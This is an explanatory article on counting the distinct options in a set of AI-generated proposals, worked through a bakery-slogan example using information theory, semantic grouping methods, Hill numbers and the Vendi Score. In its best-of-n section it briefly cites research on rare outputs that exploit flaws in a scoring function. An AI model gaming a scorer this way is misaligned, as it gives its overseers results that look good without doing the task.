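# How many real options a set of AI proposals contains

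## What a choice among k proposals can decide

Programs that write text or make pictures often return several results for one request and leave a person to pick among them. An image generator may show four pictures at a time, and a chatbot user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. Each complete output is a proposal, and the k proposals a person chooses from make up a menu. The person contributes to the final result through both the request and the pick. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures the request's contribution by estimating what share of the information in a finished text comes from the human's input. Information theory, the mathematical study of messages and choices, measures the pick in bits. A person who picks one of k proposals decides at most log2 k bits, and fewer when some of the proposals are near-copies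 of others.

### The bit and the ceiling

A bit of selection is one halving of the possibilities, so choosing one of two slogans is one bit. Choosing one of k slogans takes log₂(k) halvings, which means 4 options give 2 bits, 8 give 3 and 16 give 4. Each additional bit requires doubling the menu, so a reader has to read 2 more slogans to go from 1 bit to 2, but 512 more to go from 9 bits to 10.

The idea of selection as elimination goes back to the engineer Ralph Hartley. In a 1928 passage that The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* reproduces, he explains that in the sentence "Apples are red", the first word rules out other fruit and the last rules out other colors. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited Hartley with the choice of a logarithm and gave practical reasons for it. For example, two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one,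 and only a logarithm of the number of possible messages gives that result. Shannon took the word "bit" from J. W. Tukey. He also limited the measure to equally likely choices, a condition that users of log2 k tend to forget.

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reaches the same number in a different way. It proposes to measure how strongly a process steers toward what it prefers by taking the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, and counting how many times the full set must be halved to get down to that fraction. Reaching the best of eight outcomes therefore counts as 3 bits. Settling for the fourth best counts as 1 bit, because half of the outcomes are at least as good.

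### Three conditions for reaching it

The figure log2 k depends only on the length of the menu. For a pick to be worth that much, three things must hold.

A choice among proposals decides something only if they differ in ways the chooser cares about. Two slogans that differ only by a comma are different texts, but a person who doesn't care about the comma decides nothing by picking one over the other.

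A choice among k proposals settles the full log₂ k bits only if each proposal was also equally likely to be the wanted one, as judged by an observer who knows the proposals but not the person's preferences. Shannon's entropy, the average information in a choice, is highest when all the options are equally probable. If the observer could have guessed with 90 percent confidence which of two slogans a client would take, the client's choice settles about 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

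Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces for typing have run into this problem with real data. In these systems, a paralyzed user attends to one character in a grid, and software infers the character from brain signals. The standard formula for bits per selection assumes that every character is equally probable and that selections are independent. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, recalculated the results of eleven published studies without those assumptions. One system's rate fell from 15.8 bits per minute under the standard formula to 12.6 after they accounted for ordinary letter frequencies, and to 7.5 after they also accounted for the two preceding letters. More than half of its apparent information had been predictable. English spelling is very predictable, so the drop may be a different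 size for slogans or images, but predictability still reduces the information in those choices.

The last condition is that the pick follows the person's preference and not chance. A hurried client who clicks the first of eight slogans without reading the others still eliminates seven, but the pick gives no information about what the client wanted. Shannon's conditional entropy measures how uncertain the pick remains once the preference is known. Subtracting it from the pick's total uncertainty gives the person's contribution, which is zero for the hurried client. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing* calculates the opposite extreme, in which a user of a brain-computer interface selects one of ten targets every four seconds and never errs. Each selection then contributes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the study describes the resulting rate as a theoretical maximum. Real choosers fall between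 these extremes, and the same subtraction gives their exact contribution.

### Eight slogans for a bakery

Suppose a baker asks a language model for a slogan and gets eight.

1. Baked fresh every morning
2. Fresh from our oven to your table
3. The freshest loaf in town
4. Warm bread, straight from the oven
5. Today's bread, baked today
6. A family bakery since 1962
7. Three generations, one recipe
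8. Good bread for less

The nominal figure for this menu is log2 8, or 3 bits. But slogans 1 to 5 all say that the bread is fresh, 6 and 7 say that the bakery is a family business, and 8 says that it is cheap. If the baker cares about the message and not much about the phrasing, the menu has only three options. One pick among three decides at most log2 3, or 1.58 bits, roughly half the nominal figure. The five fresh-bread slogans are near-duplicates, meaning proposals that differ in wording but not in anything the chooser cares about.

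Even three is a somewhat generous count, because it gives the lone slogan about price the same weight as a group of five. The effective number of options is the number of equally common, wholly different options that would give the same diversity. It takes group sizes into account and is below three here.

For a baker who does care about phrasing, the first five slogans are five real options, and the ceiling moves back up toward 3 bits. The slogans are the same in both cases, so we can't count the real options until we have settled what the chooser cares about.

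### Several menus in a row

People who work seriously with these tools rarely choose from just one set of proposals. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern Branwen added up the information he had put into one illustration made with Midjourney, an image generator. He counted under 20 bits from selection, which took 5 to 10 rounds of picking the best of four samples at under 2 bits a round.

Ten successive picks among four pictures select one of 4^10 paths, or about a million, which is at most 20 bits. A person would have to look at about a million pictures to get 20 bits from a single pick. Ten rounds of four can reach the same total with only forty pictures, provided that each round decides something the earlier rounds left open.

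That proviso matters when adding up the rounds. Shannon showed that the uncertainty of two events together is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties, and equals the sum only if the events are independent. Someone who passed over the garish pictures in round one will probably do so again in round two, so part of the second pick was already foreseeable. Branwen calls all his numbers upper bounds because the choices are probably quite predictable and carry much less information than they seem to. His tally is one person's estimate of one session, but it is still a useful model of the accounting because it counts rounds, applies the ceiling to each and labels the result as a ceiling.

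### How a menu comes about

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the complete text, so a model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over whole slogans. The usual way to generate eight slogans is to draw from that distribution eight times. Xie and colleagues built their test data this way, generating five outputs for every human input at a temperature of 0.7 to get varied results.

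Temperature is a setting that rescales the probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 further favor the likelier tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. If the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one a 90 percent probability, a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 96 percent.

The shape of the distribution depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from web pages and books. Post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained its open model OLMo 3 first on sample answers to imitate, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Many post-trained assistants show mode collapse, meaning their outputs concentrate on a few typical answers where many would be acceptable.

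Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by sending four current models five near-identical requests along the lines of "Write a story". Just over half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 56 percent of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". If every draw has that same 56 percent chance, a set of four stories from this model has about a 77 percent chance of containing the title at least twice. Two stories with the same title may still differ, but a reader hoping for a choice of subject would not get much of one.

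### Why repeated draws repeat themselves

The draws are independent, so a theme that has already turned up is just as likely to turn up again. If a model puts 90 percent of its probability on slogans about freshness, on average about seven of eight draws will be about freshness, and all eight will be in 43 percent of such sets. The wording will still vary from draw to draw, because there are many ways to say that bread is fresh, and most of the randomness is in which one the model picks.

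In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from one model and keeps the one rated highest by a scoring function, which stands in for the person. Many papers had given the divergence between the model's output distributions before and after selection as log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows without limit as n grows. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. After n draws, the better output wins with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which soon gets close to certainty, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or one bit, however large n is.

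Beirami and colleagues found that the formula is roughly right when every output is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice. Whole slogans seem to meet this condition, but themes do not. When a baker chooses by theme, the theme is the outcome, so her situation is much closer to the two-output model than to the one the formula describes.

Selection also cannot return anything that the model did not draw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about best-of-n, where the chance of finding a rare output depends on its probability and the number of draws. The paper is concerned with rare outputs that exploit flaws in a scoring function, but the same arithmetic applies to rare good ideas. A theme with a 1 percent chance per draw appears in fewer than 8 percent of eight-slogan menus. If the model seldom mentions the baker's best selling point,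 she will probably never see it, however carefully she reads the eight slogans.

The rare outputs do exist. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated more than 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found heavy reuse of stock words, openings and rhymes alongside a long tail of much more varied material. They note that users tend to miss the repetition because a single output looks original and the pattern shows only across many outputs. Switching models may not help. Two models from different developers, given the same request for a haiku about prison, opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

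Anyone can see that those two lines are nearly the same, but a program that has to check thousands of pairs needs a numerical measure of similarity. Matthews and Hamilton used word overlap, the share of distinct content words that two poems have in common. This measure is simple and transparent, but it would rate "Baked fresh every morning" and "Today's bread, baked today" as almost unrelated because they share only one word. The common alternative is to use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. With a good embedding, the two slogans should score high.

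## Deciding which differences between proposals count

Similarity scores vary by degree, but counting options requires judging whether two proposals are the same or different. That judgment depends on who is choosing. The baker's menu has eight options by wording and three by message, but only two if she cares only whether the slogan mentions price, since one slogan does and seven don't. Her choice then carries at most 1 bit of information.

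A person can sort eight slogans by eye, but sorting thousands of outputs takes a program, and the program needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. The common rules differ a lot in how much computation they need, and they tend to produce different errors.

### Comparing the words

The simplest rule is exact match. A program puts each text in lower case, strips the punctuation and groups the texts that are then identical. This takes almost no compute and never merges two texts with different words, but it counts every paraphrase as a new option. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which exact match counts as three answers. The rule works well when an answer is a single word or number, such as the result of a dice roll.

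Word overlap, which Matthews and Hamilton used to compare poems, is a less strict test. The program groups texts that score above some cutoff. This takes nearly as little compute, but it can separate texts that mean the same thing and group texts that don't. "Warm bread, straight from the oven" and "Baked fresh every morning" carry the same message but have no word in common, so a cutoff low enough to group them would group every pair of proposals. "Warm bread, straight from the oven" does share "bread" with "Good bread for less", which carries a different message.

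The problem extends beyond invented slogans. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores of overlap in words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. All three diverged from human judgments of whether two outputs were equivalent.

### Checking whether each text implies the other

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect answers that a model had made up. If a model answers the same question ten times, the answers are probably arbitrary if they have ten different meanings, but probably not if they differ only in phrasing. To tell these cases apart, the team grouped answers by meaning, using a rule that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar had introduced in 2023. The rule puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Semantic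 entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how to group answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group, checking whether each entails the other. Either a general language model or a smaller model trained only to detect entailment can do the checking. The answer joins the first group where both checks succeed, or starts a new group if there is none. Eight proposals need 14 checks if they all mean the same thing and up to 56 if they all differ. A hundred proposals can need 9,900.

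This rule tends to create too many groups. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and one answer gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and the model appeared uncertain. The researchers comment that the difference probably didn't matter in that context, and that grouping takes judgment. The rule does worse on slogans. A bakery can be a family business since 1962 without three generations having shared one recipe, so the rule would separate slogans 6 and 7. It would also separate most of the fresh-bread slogans from one another. Strict entailment would probably produce seven or eight groups from the bakery menu, hardly better than exact match.

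Longer texts are also harder to compare because they make many claims, and two texts may agree on only some of them. If GPT-4 rewrites a sentence of a biography, one version may cover the person's family and another their profession. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by splitting each biography into single claims and comparing answers to a question about each claim. That works for facts, but a story or an advertisement is harder to split this way.

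McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, checked the rule against a person's grouping. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 131 questions 100 times each. Each question, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven, had several right answers. A human annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then measured pairwise agreement, the share of pairs on which the program and the annotator agreed about whether two answers were the same. They also tried grouping answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above a cutoff.

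| Method | Agreement when the annotator found several groups | Agreement when the annotator found one group |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, checked by a language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mutual entailment, checked by a small entailment model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, cutoff 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, cutoff 0.925 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, cutoff 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, cutoff 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

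Entailment did best on most measures, but embeddings with a tight cutoff came close and cost far less. However, the texts were short factual answers, which are about the easiest to group by meaning, and a single annotator supplied the correct grouping. McCabe and colleagues used the small entailment model for the rest of their work because it did about as well as the language model and cost less.

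The rule is still used to detect made-up answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, keeps the two-way check and changes only the model that performs it.

### Training a classifier on human judgments

An entailment check tests whether two texts make the same claims. When someone is choosing between proposals, it is more useful to know whether the second offers them anything the first didn't. Zhang and colleagues define equivalence on this basis, treating two outputs as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent.

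They labeled 1,100 pairs of model outputs by hand, then used 1,000 to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and kept 100 to test it. To sort a set of outputs, the program compares each new output with a random member of each existing group and puts it in the first group where the classifier judges the two to be the same answer. If none match, the output starts a new group. The number of groups is the benchmark's measure of how many distinct answers a model gives. The labeling takes a lot of work but happens only once, and the finished classifier takes little compute to run.

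The classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 on the test pairs. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen equivalent pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-equivalent pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier outperformed the word-based scores and two OpenAI models that the team fine-tuned on the same labels. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79 percent in the main text and 71 percent in an appendix, and with only 100 test pairs, either figure could be off by about nine points.

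Errors on single pairs add up when a program counts groups. Suppose the classifier wrongly judges one in five pairs of different outputs to be the same. If five groups already exist, the program compares a new option with each of them, and the chance of at least one false match is 67 percent if the errors are independent. The more varied a set is, the more a classifier like this will undercount it.

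Training also fixes which differences a classifier counts. Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in style, tone and length because they thought these were of little use to the user, but a client choosing a slogan may care mostly about tone. A classifier may also need new labels for a new kind of text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a second classifier to compare solutions to math problems, which NoveltyBench doesn't cover. That classifier was right on 89 percent of 200 held-out examples.

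### Having a language model name the idea

A general language model can also do the sorting without special training. One way is to show it two proposals and ask whether the second would give a reader substantially new information, as a prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* does. This again requires a model call for every comparison.

Labeling can group a hundred responses in one model call, where entailment could need thousands. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, 100 responses to the same prompt at a time and had it assign each response to one core idea. Responses with the same label form a group.

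The typical error is to lose rare ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled metaphors this way, they kept only ideas that at least 10 of the 100 responses shared. About 20 percent of the responses to a plain request fit none of these ideas, and the share rose to about 40 percent when the request asked for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues say their method can't distinguish whether these leftovers are many small new ideas or just odd responses that are hard to classify. This is a serious loss for someone putting together a menu, because the less obvious options would be among the leftovers.

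Having models judge text that models wrote is also somewhat circular. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models prefer text resembling their own output, and that ratings change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. They therefore reject using model ratings to measure how similar model outputs are. They defend labels, arguing that anyone can check a label such as "compares time to a river" against the response.

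That is a reasonable defense, but people did very little of the checking. In a separate exercise, the team labeled what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, with people labeling 15 and Claude Fable 5 labeling the rest. Another model instance, which saw only the text, then relabeled 100 at random and matched all the original labels once synonyms were treated as equal. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but weaker evidence that a person would have grouped the metaphors the same way.

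### Setting a cutoff on cosine similarity

Among methods that take meaning into account, a cutoff on cosine similarity needs the least computation, because the program computes only one embedding for each text and comparing two embeddings is simple arithmetic. Published cutoffs vary. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses 0.75 in a version of semantic entropy that replaces the entailment check with a multilingual embedding model. Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models converge on the same ideas, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

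Schaeffer and colleagues tested the 0.8 cutoff on responses that 43 open-weight models had written to 50 prompts, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of responses to different prompts as their baseline. Those pairs have a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, and 99.95 percent of them fall below 0.8. But two responses to the same prompt will share a topic, vocabulary and format, which raises their similarity even if their ideas have nothing in common. A fairer baseline is the similarity of two responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief.

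The team built this baseline in two ways. For all 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings and paired responses from different clusters, which gave a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 of the prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the core ideas from the text alone and paired responses with different labels, which gave a median of 0.70. At the 0.8 cutoff, 32 percent of the different-idea pairs from the first method and 20 percent from the second would have counted as converged. At a 0.7 cutoff, the figures were 61 and 54 percent.

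Eight proposals make 28 pairs. If all eight expressed different ideas and these rates held, a cutoff of 0.8 would wrongly join six to nine of the pairs. A better cutoff wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. In the 15 labeled prompts, cosine similarity predicted whether two responses shared an idea with a median AUC of 0.73. NoveltyBench's classifier scored higher, at 0.81, but the two tests used different texts, and one used labels from a model while the other used labels from people.

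Schaeffer and colleagues note that their baseline includes any writing style that models share, because all their responses came from models. Measuring how much that style contributes would require a matching set of human responses. They started collecting one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use it. They also note that the baseline rises with finer labels, because splitting one idea in two turns same-idea pairs into different-idea pairs.

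Some of the convergence remains under the fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 percent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling setting meant to increase variety, about two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. So the test is good evidence against using 0.8 to decide whether two proposals are the same, but it doesn't settle the dispute over how alike the models' ideas are.

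The results from McCabe and colleagues are consistent with this. In their test, cutoffs of 0.90 and above agreed fairly well with the annotator, and 0.85 was too loose. But they used a different embedding model, and a similarity of 0.85 in one model may not be equivalent to 0.85 in another.

### How fine the groups should be

Granularity is how finely a method divides a set into groups. Coarser groups give smaller counts. Many methods have a setting that controls granularity, and changing it can greatly change the count. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses to each of twelve requests for a metaphor, then grouped them with a program that looks for dense clusters of embeddings. When they allowed groups as small as 5 responses, the program found a median of 32.5 groups per request. The median fell to 11.5 with a minimum group size of 15, and to 4 with a minimum of 50.

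Changing the method also changes the count. For the 750 metaphors about time, three clustering programs found 11, 14 and 31 groups, while counting by label found 37 different things that time was compared to. The authors point out that a coarser reading would have merged the ocean and the tide into the river, and that a finer one would have split the river further.

Even with better software, the number of options will depend on the rule for deciding which proposals count as the same, because the right level of detail depends on what the count is for. The number means little without that rule, and two counts are comparable only if they use the same one.

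### Writing the rule down and checking it

The chooser should write down which differences matter to her before she sees the proposals, since it is easy to invent distinctions afterward to justify a favorite. One sentence can be enough. The baker might write, "Two slogans are the same if they give a customer the same reason to buy." It also helps to list differences that don't count, such as phrasing or length. For unclear cases, she can apply NoveltyBench's definition by asking whether, having seen one slogan, she would still want to see the other.

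She then sorts a sample by hand before looking at how any program grouped it. The sample should be larger than a single menu because small samples miss rare groups. In an example from McCabe and colleagues, the second most common kind of answer is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With five kinds, the rarest turns up less than once on average in ten draws. Fifty outputs are manageable because she only has to place each one in a group, and doing so determines which of the 1,225 pairs count as the same.

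Some slogans will be hard to sort. "Three generations, one recipe" could be about the family or about a recipe that never changes. The baker should write down each ruling as she makes it and then recheck earlier slogans, because a rule added at the fortieth may change where the fifth belongs. Schaeffer and colleagues had this problem with their metaphors. Each new labeling rule applied only to later responses, so they had to correct for it with a separate pass at the end.

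The next step is to run the automatic method on the same sample and compare the two groupings pair by pair. Overall agreement can be misleading here. When the baker sorts her eight slogans by message, 11 of the 28 pairs are the same and 17 are different. Exact match labels all 28 different, so it agrees with her on 61 percent of pairs while finding none of the near-duplicates. An entailment check that joined only slogans 1 and 5 would agree on 64 percent and count seven options where she counts three. It is better to look separately at the share of same pairs that the method joined and the share of different pairs that it kept apart. Exact match scores 0 of 11 on the first and 17 of 17 on the second.

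If the method joins too many or too few proposals, she can move the cutoff or reword the instructions and try again. The final check needs a fresh hand-sorted sample, because a cutoff adjusted to fit one sample will look better on that sample than on others. Each new kind of request also needs its own check. Given the spread from 0.26 to 0.90, a cutoff that separates slogan ideas well may join nearly everything when the baker asks for names for a new loaf.

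## Computing the effective number of options

Calculating the effective number of options starts with each group's share of the menu. The baker's slogans, sorted by message, have shares of 5/8 for freshness, 2/8 for the family and 1/8 for price.

### Entropy and the Hill numbers

Multiplying each share by the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal and adding the products gives the entropy of a set of shares. For the bakery shares, this is 0.42 + 0.50 + 0.38, or 1.30 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equal groups. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, here 2.46, so the menu is as varied as one with 2.46 equally common messages. Most papers take natural logarithms and raise e to the result, which gives the same number of options.

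Ecologists have the same problem when most of the animals in a habitat belong to one or two species. In 1973 the ecologist M. O. Hill showed that the entropy-based number is one member of a family, now known as the Hill numbers. The Hill number of order q is

(p₁^q + p₂^q + p₃^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

The effective number of options is the sum of the groups' shares, each raised to the power q, with that sum then raised to the power 1/(1−q). If the groups are equal in size, the result is the same for every q. If they are unequal, a higher q shrinks small shares proportionally more than large ones, so rare groups count for less and the effective number falls.

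| Order q | What the formula becomes | Bakery menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of groups | 3 |
| 1 | The exponential of the entropy | 2.46 |
| 2 | 1 over the sum of the squared shares | 2.13 |
| Infinity | 1 over the largest share | 1.6 |

The formula would divide by zero at order q = 1, so ecologists use its limit as q approaches 1, which is the exponential of the entropy.

Order 0 counts only whether a message appears, so a message carried by one stray slogan raises it as much as a message carried by five. Order 1 weights each group in proportion to its share. If someone draws a slogan from the menu at random, puts it back and draws again, the chance that both carry the same message is 30/64, or 47 percent. The order 2 value, 2.13, is the reciprocal of that chance. Order infinity depends only on the biggest group, so it is useful for detecting a model that keeps returning to one answer.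 Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, studied image generators and recommended orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders are sensitive to rare kinds of image, and order infinity for detecting duplicates. For a person choosing from a menu, the right order depends on how that person picks.

The ranking of two menus can also reverse when the order q changes. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, compared surveys of a Caribbean coral reef from 1996 and 2005. The reef had lost three species by the later survey, so its order-0 number fell. But the remaining species were more evenly spread, and the number rose by two or three at every order from 1 upward. They recommend plotting the number against q and reading the whole curve, and note that orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually give a good idea of its shape.

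### Replacing groups with similarities

Hill numbers are computed from whatever grouping is chosen, so one doubtful grouping decision can change them. If the baker decides that "Three generations, one recipe" is about the recipe and not the family, she has four groups, with shares of 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The order-0 number rises from 3 to 4 and the order-1 number from 2.46 to 2.93, although the slogans haven't changed.

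Leinster and Cobbold let two groups be partly alike, using a table that gives every pair a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). For the bakery, suppose two slogans with the same message have a similarity of 0.9 and two with different messages have a similarity of 0.1. These numbers are made up for the example.

The next step is to average each slogan's similarity to all eight slogans on the menu, including itself. Leinster and Cobbold call this average the slogan's ordinariness, and it is high when much of the menu resembles the slogan. It is (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/8, or 0.6125, for a freshness slogan, 0.3125 for a family slogan and 0.2125 for the price slogan.

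The last step is to average the eight ordinariness values and take the reciprocal. A menu full of similar slogans has a high average ordinariness and therefore a low effective number. The order q decides which kind of average to use. Order 2 uses the plain average, which is 0.4875 and gives an effective number of 2.05. Order 1 uses the geometric mean (multiply the eight values and take the eighth root), which is 0.453 and gives 2.21. Order infinity uses the largest value. Writing z for ordinariness, the general formula is

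(p₁z₁^(q−1) + p₂z₂^(q−1) + p₃z₃^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q))

where each p is now the share of a single slogan, or 1/8. If slogans with the same message had a similarity of exactly 1 and all others exactly 0, the ordinariness of a slogan would equal its group's share and the formula would return the Hill numbers.

Accounting for similarity makes the count much less sensitive to how the boundaries between options are drawn. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Biologists then reclassify the last as two species with shares of 0.3 each, and the order-infinity Hill number doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, the similarity-sensitive number barely changes.

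Accounting for similarity can also reverse a comparison. In a survey of one subfamily of Ecuadorian butterflies, the forest canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order when Leinster and Cobbold ignored similarity. After they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at all orders above about 1, because one genus made up most of the canopy population. They admit that 0.5 was arbitrary, but argue that ignoring similarity is also a choice, since it means assuming that different species have nothing in common.

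### The Vendi Score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) uses the same kind of similarity table but calculates the effective number from its eigenvalues. The calculation for n proposals has four steps.

1. Fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair of proposals, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the result. They are never negative if the similarities come from a suitable function, such as cosine similarity, and they add up to 1.
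4. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, compute their entropy and take the exponential.

The eigenvalues are easiest to picture with embeddings. Each text is an arrow of length 1, and similar texts point in similar directions. The largest eigenvalue is the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along the direction they follow most. The next is the share along the direction they follow most at right angles to the first, and so on. The score is 1 for eight identical texts, which have a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and 8 for eight texts with nothing in common, which have eight eigenvalues of 1/8.

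For the bakery table, the eigenvalues are 0.582, 0.235, 0.121 and five of 0.0125 each. The three large ones are close to the group shares of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Pasarkar and Dieng proved that they would match exactly if slogans within a group were identical and slogans in different groups had nothing in common. The five small ones come from differences in wording within the groups, four from the fresh-bread slogans and one from the two family slogans. The entropy of the eigenvalues is 1.185 in natural logarithms, and its exponential, 3.27, is the Vendi Score.

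Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to every order by replacing the shares in the Hill formula with eigenvalues. The table compares the three methods on the bakery menu.

| Order q | Hill number of the three groups | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.41 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.21 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 2.45 |
| Infinity | 1.6 | 1.63 | 1.72 |

Other fields use similar measures. Friedman and Dieng point out that their Vendi Score equals the effective rank of the similarity table, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in signal processing in 2007. Physicists and neuroscientists use the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. When the eigenvalues add up to 1, this is the order-2 Vendi Score, so the bakery table has a participation ratio of 2.45. Both measures count the directions along which a set of points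 spreads out, with weak directions counting for less. Researchers usually subtract the average point before computing a participation ratio. This removes whatever all the points have in common, so the result can differ a lot from a Vendi Score on the same data.

The most common alternative is a simpler calculation that averages the dissimilarity of all pairs, which gives a number between 0 and 1 rather than a number of options. Friedman and Dieng object that this average flattens out as diversity grows. If items fall into equal-sized groups, identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, the average rises from 0.5 for two groups to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight (counting each item's zero distance to itself), while an effective number doubles each time.

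### Why the two similarity measures disagree

At order 1, the same table gives a Leinster-Cobbold number of 2.21 and a Vendi Score of 3.27. The gap appears in two steps from a simpler table, in which slogans with the same message have a similarity of 1, all others have a similarity of 0, and both methods give 2.46. Raising the similarity between slogans with different messages from 0 to 0.1 lowers the Leinster-Cobbold number to 2.08 and the Vendi Score to 2.44. Then lowering the similarity between slogans with the same message from 1 to 0.9 raises the Leinster-Cobbold number to 2.21 and the Vendi Score to 3.27.

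So small differences between near-duplicates raise the Vendi Score substantially, while a faint resemblance between different options barely changes it. At order 2, the Leinster-Cobbold number is 1 over the average similarity in the table, and the Vendi Score is 1 over the average squared similarity. Squaring turns 0.1 into 0.01 and 0.9 into 0.81, which nearly doubles its distance from 1. At order 1, the differences between near-duplicates count even more, because entropy gives small shares more weight than their size. The five small eigenvalues add up to only 6 percent of the total but supply 23 percent of the entropy.

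For a baker who cares only about the message, 3.27 is too high. The menu has only three messages, but the score also counts variations in phrasing.

A different menu supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the baker gets four slogans, a plain one and a funny one about freshness and a plain one and a funny one about the family, and cares about message and tone equally. Two slogans have a similarity of 0.5 if they share only a message or only a tone, and 0 if they share neither. A second menu has the plain slogan about freshness twice and the funny slogan about the family twice. The baker has more to choose from on the first menu. But every slogan on both menus has an ordinariness of 0.5, so the Leinster-Cobbold number is 2 for both, at every order. The order-1 Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first menu and 2 for the second.

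Friedman and Dieng make the same argument with colored shapes. They say that average similarity and the Leinster-Cobbold measure both ignore correlations between features, such as whether tone and message vary together or separately in the slogan example.

### The comparison on 53 datasets

*Which Similarity-Sensitive Entropy (Sentropy)?* (Nguyen, Couch and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 22 image collections and 31 tables of data. It also proves that the Vendi Score is never lower than the Leinster-Cobbold number for the same similarity table at any order from 0 up, if the similarities lie between 0 and 1 and the table has no negative eigenvalues. The bakery figures fit this at all four orders.

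Nguyen and colleagues' clearest example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took 10,000 of the images, placed them on a two-dimensional map that puts similar images close together, and turned the distances into similarities. The Leinster-Cobbold number was 12.5, which they interpret as ten digits plus variation in how people write them, minus the resemblance between digits such as 4, 7 and 9. The Vendi Score was 95.9, which is the effective number of basic images that one would have to blend to reproduce the collection. Many of those basic images don't look like any digit.

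The gaps between the two methods were large for the image collections and smaller for the data tables, where the methods sometimes agreed. Neither method's result tracked the number of clusters that a standard clustering program found.

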